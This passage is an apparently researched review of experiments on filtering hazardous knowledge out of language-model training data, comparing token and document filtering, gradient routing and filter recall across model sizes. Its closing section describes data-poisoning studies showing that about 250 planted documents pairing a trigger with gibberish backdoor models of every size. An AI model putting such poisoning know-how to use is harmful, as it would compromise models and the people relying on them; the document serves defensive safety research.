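Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They used educational web pages because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web pages. At each size, they trained one model on all the text and three more on text with the medicine filtered out, each by a different method. Their definition of medicine covered diagnosis, treatment, drugs, physiology, immunology and virology, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics. They measured each model's loss on medical articles, biology articles and papers from unrelated fields.

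The document filter was the standard kind, which drops whole pages. Token filtering needs a label for every token, which is harder to get. Rathi and Radford made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Another language model then identified 600 of these features as medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

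Running this on the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers ran it on a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on the results. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token because it needs that context to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus.

They tried two ways of filtering the tokens that the classifier flagged. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input, but training ignores its predictions of them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the input. Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn the harmless words around the medical ones, but it doesn't fully stop the model from learning about the medical ones. If "botulism" helps to predict a harmless word later in the sentence, such as "canned", training can still teach the model something about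 botulism.

Token filtering has an advantage over document filtering because medical text is scattered across many pages. Only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a little medical text, such as an article on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, so at least 19% of all pages were more than a tenth medical but stayed in the training data. Only half the tokens on the flagged pages were medical, and the document filter removed the other half too.

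Document filtering did worse even though its classifier was better at its own task than the token classifier, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89. Rathi and Radford also tested whether the choice of threshold explained the difference, by training 521-million-parameter models with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology.

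Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2 (Radford et al., 2019) was meant to learn from English pages, but it picked up basic French from the little French that some of them quoted. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training updates that push a model away from medical knowledge, suggests that token filtering may matter more as models grow. A larger model may have enough capacity to keep medical knowledge despite those updates, so it becomes more important to remove the medical passages that document filtering leaves behind. The paper's experiments also use medicine and stop at about 1 billion parameters.

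### How far filtering set the medical models back

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering produced a compute slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal produced a slowdown of over 7,000 times. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, and token filtering was the more effective of the two at every size.

Each slowdown is equivalent to a reduction in model size. In compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

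The 7,000-fold slowdown is much less certain than the 30-fold one. The largest model in the series used nearly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 30-fold slowdown falls within the range that Rathi and Radford tested. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series, so they seem to have extended the baseline curve past its last measured point to get that figure. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of several, the slowdown is still enormous.

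The 1.8-billion-parameter models were also given some training on multiple-choice questions, then tested on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both. Their scores on other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. Scores at chance are hard to interpret, though, because a model that is close to getting questions right and one that is far from it can both score 25%.

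The written answers are more informative. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source but confused the cause with salmonella and a fungal toxin. The model trained with loss masking answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. Over a larger set of health questions, token filtering made answers 10 or 20 times less likely to be correct (the paper gives both figures), while document filtering had a smaller effect.

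Rathi and Radford tested how well a simple classifier could tell medical tokens from other tokens using only a model's internal activity. The classifier did worse with small models trained with token filtering than with small unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as the models grew. So a larger filtered model may be nearly as good as an unfiltered one at recognising that a passage is medical and still be far worse at predicting what comes next.

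The slowdowns also depend on filtering from the start. In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, turning the filter on 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a 1-billion-parameter model forgot text it had seen only in the first quarter of training. But their inserted text was a tiny fraction of the corpus, while medicine made up a substantial part of the corpus in the filtering tests, and a model probably forgets a few passages more easily than a whole subject.

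### Seven sizes and three missing subjects

Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and used subjects closer to those that worry developers. Their general training text consisted of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised software. At every model size, the four subjects together equalled 1% of the size of the general text, or about 0.25% each.

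They mainly wanted to test whether a form of gradient routing could match data filtering. Gradient routing is a training method that confines what a model learns from labelled text to a removable part of the network. At each model size, they trained a baseline on all the data and a filtered model on the general text plus virology, leaving out the other three subjects. The table gives the filtered models' compute ratios, where 1 means the filtered model did as well as the fully trained baseline.

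| Parameters | General training tokens | Three removed subjects (average) | Virology (kept) | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.665 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 0.581 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.540 | 0.931 | 0.912 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 0.500 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.491 | 0.907 | 0.991 |
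| 2 billion (single run) | 40.3 billion | 0.427 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| 5 billion (single run) | 99.4 billion | 0.419 | 1.006 | 0.977 |

On the removed subjects, the smallest filtered model matched its baseline from two-thirds of the way through training, while the largest matched its baseline from only 42% of the way through. The corresponding ratios for virology and general text stayed fairly close to 1, so filtering held larger models back more on the removed subjects without increasingly holding them back elsewhere.

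The ratio for the removed subjects falls more slowly at larger sizes, however. It fell by 0.165 between 50 million and 400 million parameters, an eightfold increase, but by only 0.081 between 400 million and 5 billion, more than a twelvefold increase. The values up to 800 million parameters are averages of three training runs, but the last two come from single runs, so the small drop from 0.427 to 0.419 could easily be noise. The 5-billion-parameter run also mixed subjects differently within each training update. That probably doesn't matter much here, since the same change in two related methods at 200 million parameters moved the ratio by 0.01 at most.

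In the scaling experiment, the gap widened with model size on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Roland and colleagues describe it as a gap on virology in a post about the research, but the filtered models in that experiment kept virology, so it did not measure how the effect of removing virology changes with model size.

The average also hides large differences between the three subjects. Roland and colleagues give a breakdown by subject for gradient routing at 800 million parameters, where its average ratio was almost the same as filtering's (0.494 against 0.491). The ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. So removing Lisp worked very well, but a model without its cybersecurity module still did as well on cybersecurity papers as the baseline had three-quarters of the way through training.

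This is probably partly because the team labelled each document by its dataset, so an educational web page about computer security counted as general text and stayed in. By contrast, the team removed all Lisp from the general code. Cybersecurity also overlaps with ordinary programming and networking, and the filtered models were trained on plenty of both.

Lisp alone can't have produced the trend at the larger sizes, although its ratio is far below those of the other two subjects. With gradient routing, the three ratios add up to 1.48 at 800 million parameters and 1.26 at 5 billion, a fall of 0.22. Lisp could contribute at most 0.07 of that fall before its ratio reached zero, so at least two-thirds came from nuclear physics and cybersecurity. Results below 800 million parameters aren't broken down by subject, so the same check isn't possible there.

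### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculation. An untrained model that gives each of the 50,304 tokens in their vocabulary an equal probability has a loss of 10.8 on nuclear physics papers. Most of what a small model learns about those papers is ordinary English, such as grammar, common words, and how sentences tend to continue. It can learn all of that from general text, so a small filtered model loses little. A large baseline has learned ordinary English well, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning about nuclear physics, which a large filtered model can't learn from general text.

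This fits Gu and colleagues' experiments on rare biographies, in which small models learned almost nothing from material that larger models learned well. Removing 0.25% of a small model's training text can hardly hurt the model if it would have learned almost nothing from that text.

The two findings that seem to conflict may have the same cause, which is that a larger model learns more from each specialist document. In a scaling experiment on filtering, the unfiltered model has all the specialist documents, so this higher sample efficiency widens the gap between the models and makes filtering look more effective. In a real training run where a filter misses some documents, the same efficiency would help the filtered model learn from them. Roland and colleagues' scaling results can't separate these two effects, because they removed each specialist dataset completely and left in whatever the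 general text contained on the same subjects.

### Comparing a slowdown of 7,000 with a ratio of 0.42

The two studies find a trend in the same direction, but their headline numbers are very different. Much of the difference comes from the measures they use. A slowdown compares a filtered model with finished models of other sizes, while a compute ratio compares it with earlier stages of one model's training.

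If the 1.8-billion-parameter model with the slowdown of 7,000 were measured the second way, its compute ratio would be far higher than 1 in 7,000. One seven-thousandth of an unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model's training is about 16 updates, after which the model has barely begun to learn which words are common. A 22-million-parameter model trained to the end on the same compute would predict medical articles much better, and the large model would need many more than 16 updates to match it.

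It's possible to put rough limits on the conversion. Compute-optimal training is the cheapest way to reach a given loss, so a large model stopped early has to use at least as much compute as the compute-optimal model that it matches. On the other side, a larger model generally needs no more tokens than a smaller one to reach the same loss. If the smaller model used 1/S of the compute, it used 1/√S of the tokens. For a slowdown S, the compute ratio CR should therefore satisfy

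1/S ≤ CR ≤ 1/√S

The upper limit is looser because a model stopped early misses the end of training, when the learning rate falls and the loss usually drops with it.

| Result | Reported as | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, token removal, 1.8 billion parameters | slowdown of 7,000 | ratio of 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Medicine, document filtering, 1.8 billion parameters | slowdown of 30 | ratio of 0.03 to 0.18 |
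| Lisp, gradient routing, 800 million parameters | ratio of 0.07 | slowdown of 14 to 200 |
| Cybersecurity, gradient routing, 800 million parameters | ratio of 0.76 | slowdown of 1.3 to 1.7 |

With this conversion, filtering out medical documents was about as effective as removing Lisp. Token removal was still far more effective than the rest, and filtering cybersecurity data was still far less effective.

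The remaining differences probably come more from the data than from the measure used. Rathi and Radford searched web pages for medical text to remove, while Roland and colleagues removed specialist collections and did not filter the web pages. Medicine also made up a much larger share of Rathi and Radford's corpus than any specialist collection did of Roland and colleagues', so their unfiltered models had far more of it to learn from and their filtered models could fall further behind. Hazardous text is rare in real corpora, so the study by Roland and colleagues is more realistic in that respect.

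### A wider gap and a more capable model

Some simple algebra shows how a filtered model can fall further behind unfiltered ones while getting better itself.

Suppose that the loss of unfiltered models on the forget domain falls with training compute C as

L_unfiltered = K · C^(−a)

and the loss of filtered models falls more slowly, as

L_filtered = K · C^(−b)

with b smaller than a. Using the same constant K for both just means measuring compute in units that make the curves meet at C = 1. Rathi and Radford found this general pattern for medicine, with smaller exponents for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones.

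To get the slowdown, find the compute C′ at which an unfiltered model has the same loss as the filtered one:

K · C′^(−a) = K · C^(−b), so C′ = C^(b/a)

The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by this:

S = C / C′ = C^(1 − b/a)

The slowdown grows with compute as long as b is smaller than a, and the filtered model keeps improving as long as b is above zero. The table uses a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and a loss of 4 at the starting point, all made-up values chosen for easy arithmetic. It ignores any loss floor.

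| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Gap in loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 3.18 | 0.65 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 0.93 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 1.59 | 0.96 | 10,000 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by 10, but still cuts the filtered model's loss by about 21%, compared with 37% for the unfiltered model. Past a millionfold increase, the difference in loss begins to shrink while the slowdown keeps growing, so whether the gap between the models is widening depends on which measure is used.

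Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when its loss on the subject falls to 2.52. An unfiltered model reaches that loss at a compute of 100 and a filtered one at 10,000. Filtering delays the danger until compute has grown a hundredfold, which could take several years, but the filtered model at 10,000 is then as dangerous as the unfiltered one was at 100. The slowdown at that point is 100, up from 10 one row earlier, so someone who tracked only the slowdown would think filtering was working better and better even as the filtered model became dangerous.

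In general, if an unfiltered model reaches the danger level at compute C*, a filtered one reaches it at C*^(a/b). With these exponents, that is C* squared, so if an unfiltered model needed 1,000 units of compute, a filtered one would need a million. Filtering therefore delays abilities more when only very large models acquire them.

The formula also implies that the filtered model improves with scale unless the slowdown grows as fast as compute. In Rathi and Radford's series, compute grew nearly 900-fold. If token removal had stopped medical learning completely, the slowdown would have grown by the same factor, from about 8 in the smallest model to 7,000 in the largest. Their smaller but still positive exponents imply that the slowdown grew by a smaller factor and started above 8.

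Roland and colleagues say that their results are relative, and that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects. Multiplying the ratios in their table by the length of training shows the same thing. The filtered 5-billion-parameter model trained on none of the specialist papers or code in the three removed subjects, but on average it did about as well on them as an unfiltered model of its size after 42 billion tokens. By then, the unfiltered model had trained on about 100 million tokens on each subject. The 50-million-parameter baseline trained on less than 1 billion tokens in total, with only about 2.4 million on each subject.

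### Where the filtered curve might go next

The algebra assumes that the filtered model's loss keeps falling at the same rate, but there are reasons to think it could fall more slowly or more quickly. Some facts about a dangerous subject, such as the result of a particular experiment, can't be worked out from anything else. If a model never reads about them, its loss should level off at a floor, as in the scaling laws for ordinary text, but a higher one than an unfiltered model's. If the danger level lies below that floor, a filtered model never reaches it, however large it gets. The two studies cover increases in compute of about 900-fold and 10,000-fold, and over ranges like these a curve approaching a floor can look much like one that will keep falling.

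The height of the floor depends on how much a model can infer from permitted text. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary of the research by Roland's team, warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. The cybersecurity results look like an example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as open questions whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data that would take, and how the answer changes with scale. A high floor seems less likely to me for procedures than for isolated facts, because planning and troubleshooting experiments draws on skills taught throughout biology and chemistry.

 

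Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to a point, and then works worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through the filter, or from a handful of examples that a search tool retrieves. They call for scaling experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. The largest model in either study has 5 billion.

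## How much does the text a filter misses matter, and does model size change it?

In the small models tested, a filter's first few errors do the most damage. Researchers mostly have to infer whether the same errors matter more in larger models, because hardly any experiments have varied both the filter's accuracy and the model's size.

### The first errors cost the most

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering errors by making their own filter worse. They flipped a randomly chosen fraction of the labels from their best token classifier, so that the filter left more medical tokens in the training text and removed more harmless ones. At each noise level, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters.

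The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, which makes its accuracy a = 0.89. If a fraction r of the labels is then flipped, the error rate becomes

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Flipping half of them raises it to 50%, which is no better than guessing at random.

The compute slowdown on medicine fell as a power law in the classifier's error rate, so each doubling of the error rate, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divides the slowdown by the same factor. Halving the errors of an already good classifier should therefore help as much as halving those of a bad one. Rathi and Radford couldn't confirm this below 11% because they had no better classifier to start from.

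The test flipped labels in both directions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of recall. With one label in ten flipped, the model also loses nearly an extra tenth of the harmless text. Random flips are also a poor imitation of real misses, because they leave a small, even sample of all the medical text, while a real classifier misses whatever looks least like its training examples. Those misses might be vague passages that teach very little, or a whole category of document, such as forum posts full of slang.

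Shilov and colleagues isolated the effect of recall more cleanly. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. For the filtered models, they removed all but a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories and kept all the English ones. The loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few stories.

This was a harsh test for filtering. Spanish made up 718 million of the roughly 1.2 billion tokens, so a filter with 99% recall still missed about 7 million tokens, or 1.5% of the remaining text. In the earlier example with 98% recall and a hazardous share of 0.1%, the missed text was only 0.002% of the corpus, a concentration over 700 times lower. Every Spanish story also repeats the same common words, whereas a particular result in virology may appear only once or twice. I expect a few missed documents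 to matter much less for rare technical knowledge.

### Removing more text to miss less

A developer with a mediocre classifier can still get high recall by lowering its threshold and accepting many more false alarms. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million hazardous ones. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90% of them and removes 1% of the harmless text, leaving 10 million hazardous tokens and 99 billion harmless ones. At a much lower threshold, it catches 99.9% and removes half of the harmless text. That leaves 100,000 hazardous tokens, a hundredth as many as at the first threshold, and 50 billion harmless ones, about half as many.

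Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model could learn the harmless subjects well from the text left after filtering, because larger models are more sample-efficient. They tested this on models with up to 521 million parameters, using loss masking at a range of thresholds. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. At any given size, though, more aggressive filtering made the models worse at both medicine and everything else.

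Lowering the filter's threshold works only while it removes hazardous text much faster than harmless text, because the model would also learn more from each hazardous token that remains.

Shilov and colleagues' second experiment shows how much a stricter filter can weaken a model on neighbouring subjects. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. A strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, since articles on those subjects probably contain some biology. On biology, the two filtered models did as well as unfiltered models trained with 95% and 96% less compute, so the strict filter added very little. On the three neighbouring subjects, the equivalent loss of compute was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with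 the strict one. Removing whole subjects is cruder than lowering a filter's threshold, but both involve the same kind of trade-off.

Losing text to a filter may also hurt larger models more when a developer is running out of data. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that select for quality, not safety, in settings with plenty of compute and limited data. With enough compute, models did best with no filter. If the same is true of filters for hazardous data, it is a problem for Rathi and Radford's remedy, which relies on larger models to make up for the lost text, because larger models are also the most likely to need that text.

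Improving the classifier avoids this drawback. Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and the more accurate ones filtered better.

### Gradient routing and absorption

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets a model train on hazardous text but controls where in the network the knowledge ends up. After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on how the text is labelled.

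In Shilov and colleagues' version, training on the Spanish and English stories works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. Here it was 1 of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, which process it further.
2. On text labelled as Spanish, the whole network makes the predictions, but training changes only the reserved part.
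3. On text labelled as English, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. On unlabelled text, which includes any Spanish that the classifier missed, training proceeds as usual and can change every parameter.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The method still works even though, in the fourth step, the missed Spanish can change the whole network. Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled Spanish has already built features in the reserved part that help predict Spanish. These features also help with unlabelled Spanish, so the network makes smaller errors on it. Smaller errors leave less for training to correct, so it does little to build Spanish features elsewhere.

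Cloud's team found signs of this even when their labels covered only a few words. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the network's internal activity. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

Researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one part of a 700-million-parameter model and then deleted that part. They retrained the model briefly on general text to repair the damage, and then on two virology documents to see how easily the knowledge came back. The model's loss was still 0.18 higher on virology than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when the 20 routed tokens were excluded from the calculation, so the deletion had removed more than the ability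 to predict those tokens.

They also tried sending text labelled as forget data through one module and all other text through another, with the two modules never working together. Deleting the forget module removed the unwanted knowledge only when every forget document had a label. This fits the explanation, since features in one module can't reduce errors on text that only goes through the other.

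Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained with perfect labels. They measured how strongly new stories would change each part of the model if the stories had no labels. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved part, as expected, but their updates to the rest of the network were only slightly weaker than those from English stories. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not test this. The evidence that routing works despite missing labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it works.

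### Measuring leakage

To put a number on how well routing copes, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage:

leakage = E / U

U is the number of unlabelled forget tokens that the routed model trained on. E is the number of forget tokens that would give an ordinary model of the same size the same loss on the forget domain. E was found by training ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, the forget domain, until their loss on Spanish matched the routed model's.

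In their example, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the routed model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144 million, or about 0.007.

They repeated this at four sizes, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Leakage was lower in the larger models whatever the share of missing labels. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell even though the reserved part had 64 hidden units per layer at every size, so its share of each layer's units shrank from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest.

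Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with filtering, which by definition has a leakage of 1 at every model size. A filtered model that trained on 144 million missed Spanish tokens is an ordinary model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens, so E equals U. Leakage would still be 1 if a large filtered model learned ten times as much from those tokens as a small one. The measure can therefore show that routing increasingly outperforms filtering as models grow, but not whether filtering itself gets better or worse.

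Low leakage also doesn't guarantee that a model learns little. If leakage halves but each leaked token teaches the larger model much more, the larger model can end up knowing more Spanish.

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data to test their own form of gradient routing at 400 million parameters. They used the same specialist subjects as in their scaling experiment. The filter treated all unlabelled text as general text, so it missed half of the specialist documents, or about 10 million tokens per subject. The routed model trained on unlabelled text with all its modules active.

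| Method, with half the labels missing | Compute ratio on removed subjects | Compute ratio on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Gradient routing | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Routing removed the subjects far more thoroughly, but made performance on general text slightly worse. In the scaling experiment, filtering with complete labels gave a ratio of 0.50 at this size. Missing half of the specialist text therefore undid about 70% of the filter's effect. The comparison is approximate because the scaling experiment removed three subjects and this one removed four. Still, it is consistent with the other tests, in which the first part of the missed text taught the most.

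The results were averages over three training runs, but the team tested only one model size and had to change the routed model's architecture to get good performance with missing labels. They also did not directly test whether absorption explains the results.

Even when the labels are good, routing makes a model worse at general subjects. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, it removed slightly more biology than either filter, leaving the model as good at biology as an unfiltered one trained with 99% less compute. But on general subjects, the routed model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 5% less compute. Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on those subjects because more of their training covered them. A 5% loss of compute would be expensive in a very large training run, and a developer might prefer to spend the money on a better classifier.

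### Do larger models need more accurate filters?

Shilov and colleagues say that classifiers must become more accurate as models grow just to maintain the same level of protection. They inferred this from poisoning studies rather than measuring it. In those studies, a roughly constant number of planted documents was enough to change the behaviour of models of different sizes. If hazardous documents worked the same way, a filter's recall would have to rise as the corpus grew, as in the earlier example where it went from 98% to 99.98%. But researchers write poisoned documents to teach a model one simple response. Learning virology from scattered papers is a very different task and may not follow the same rule.

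A rough calculation gives the claim some support without relying on poisoning. Let m be the share of hazardous text that a filter misses, and suppose that the misses are a random sample. A filtered model with N parameters and D training tokens then sees as much hazardous text as an unfiltered model with mN parameters and mD tokens. The filtered model is larger and has read more of everything else, so it should know the hazardous subject at least as well, unless the extra clean text dilutes the hazardous text too much. The smaller, unfiltered model needs only m² times as much compute, so

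slowdown ≤ 1 / m²

| Recall | Missed share (m) | Largest possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1 million |

The slowdown could keep growing with model size if recall were perfect, but if recall is fixed below 100%, it can grow only until it reaches this ceiling. After that, filtered models would improve as fast as unfiltered ones. The ceiling makes little difference for a small model, which would learn little about a rare subject even from the full text. At some larger size, recall limits the slowdown, and a developer needs a better filter to increase it further.

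The ceiling on the slowdown is also a power law in the share of text the filter misses, the same general form that Rathi and Radford found when they flipped labels at random. Roland and colleagues' filter, which had 50% recall, had a ceiling of 4, but its compute ratio of 0.85 corresponds to a slowdown of only about 1.2 to 1.4.

But Rathi and Radford's main result exceeds the ceiling. Their token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89, and if its recall was also about 0.89, the slowdown should not have been much above 100. Token removal produced a slowdown of 7,000. The likely reason is that the classifier's misses weren't random. It probably missed tokens that were only marginally medical, and token removal had also blanked out much of the medical text around them. Which text a filter misses may therefore matter more than how much, and recall alone is an unreliable guide to how well a filter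 will work.

Another of Rathi and Radford's tests hints that the quality of the classifier matters more in larger models. They trained some token classifiers on labels that marked whole sentences or documents as medical instead of individual tokens. These classifiers made only slightly worse filters, but their disadvantage grew with model size, up to 521 million parameters. They may have differed from the original classifier in precision as well as recall, so this doesn't show that missed text caused the trend.

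Accurate classifiers may also get harder to build. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with help from models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer training the most capable model in the world can't do that. It may not need to, since recognising a virology paper is much easier than doing virology. But passages that are dangerous only in combination could be hard for any existing model to spot.

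### The missing experiment

No published study reports how model size changes the effect of a filter's recall in language models, for either a hazardous subject or a proxy domain. The closest check is *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models on data with varying shares of unsafe images and counted how many of the generated images a safety classifier judged unsafe. Nine in ten of the test prompts were attempts to get unsafe images.

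| Parameters | Unsafe output with no unsafe training images | Unsafe output with 1.2% unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| 3.6 billion | 16.3% | 19.7% |

The unsafe training images added 4.0 percentage points in the smaller model and 3.4 in the larger one. With 10,000 test images per model, the 0.6-point difference is well within sampling error, so there is no sign here that the larger model was more sensitive. But the larger model was only three times the size of the smaller one, and Friedrich and colleagues tried only two levels of contamination on it. They also measured how readily a model produces a kind of image, which is not much like knowing how to carry out a dangerous procedure.

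The team tried more levels at the smaller size, and the first unsafe images again had the most effect. Raising their share of the training data from 0% to 1.2% increased unsafe output by 4.0 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added only 0.9. When the team removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They think the model was combining elements of safe images into unsafe ones. A language model that infers hazardous knowledge from permitted text would be doing much the same.

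Two of the language-model studies came close to the missing experiment. Shilov and colleagues varied recall and false alarms over their full range, but only at 64 million parameters. They also trained ordinary models of four sizes on different amounts of Spanish to calculate leakage. This is almost the experiment needed, but they did not report whether the larger models learned more from the same amount. Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes at each level of label noise, but the noise changed recall and precision together.

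The missing experiment would use a rare forget domain, perhaps 0.1% of the corpus, and train models of several sizes at several levels of recall, such as 0%, 50%, 90%, 98%, 99.9% and 100%. The harmless text would be the same at every level, so that only recall varied. One set of runs would choose the missed documents at random, and another would use the documents that a real classifier scored lowest. For each model size, the researchers could then calculate how much of the filter's effect the missed text had undone:

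G = (L₁₀₀ − L_R) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀)

Here L₁₀₀ is the loss on the forget domain with perfect recall, L₀ is the loss with no filter, and L_R is the loss with recall R. If the losses were 3.5 with a perfect filter, 3.0 with none and 3.4 with 98% recall, G would be 0.2, so the 2% of hazardous text that got through would have taught the model 20% of what the full text teaches. If G rose with model size at a fixed recall, developers would need better filters for larger models. If G stayed constant, the same recall would preserve the same share of a perfect filter's effect at every size. The researchers would also need to report L_R, since G is a relative measure.

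The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Training models at all seven of Roland and colleagues' sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, at each of six levels of recall would take about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3 × 10²² to train a single model with 6.9 billion parameters. A second set of runs, with misses chosen by a real classifier, would roughly double the compute. The results couldn't rule out a reversal at sizes much larger than 5 billion parameters, but they could show whether G was already rising.

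## Is the effect set by the number of bad documents or by their share?

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Poisoning researchers choose exactly how many bad documents a model sees, so their experiments give the cleanest measurements of dose against model size. Nobody can set that number for the documents a real filter misses. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. For backdoors, the number of planted documents matters far more than their share of the corpus. Shilov and colleagues' case for more accurate filters depends on whether the same is true of hazardous knowledge.

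### A near-constant number of documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text, each pairing the same trigger phrase with gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

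The measure of success was perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the model's writing had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, which included over 20 times as much clean text. In the smallest model, 100 documents had no effect, even though they made up 0.0014% of the text, nearly nine times the share that worked in the largest model.

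The "near-constant" number of planted documents needed could have varied by a factor of up to 2.5 across model sizes, because the results only place it between 100 and 250 at each size. The training curves suggest that it varied by less, since the backdoors took hold after the models had seen similar numbers of planted documents.

In the main comparison, larger models also trained on more text, so their better sample efficiency might have cancelled out the dilution. The runs with half and double the text help to rule this out, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size the same. If the share of bad documents set the effect, the number needed would have quadrupled too, but it stayed between 100 and 250, a range too narrow for a fourfold change.

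The team then continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number the model had seen. The one exception was that models needed more examples when many arrived in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, missed documents scattered through a corpus would each have more effect than the same documents grouped together. Gu and colleagues found instead that only frequency per token mattered for their invented biographies.

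### Fine-tuning, and a formula for the dose

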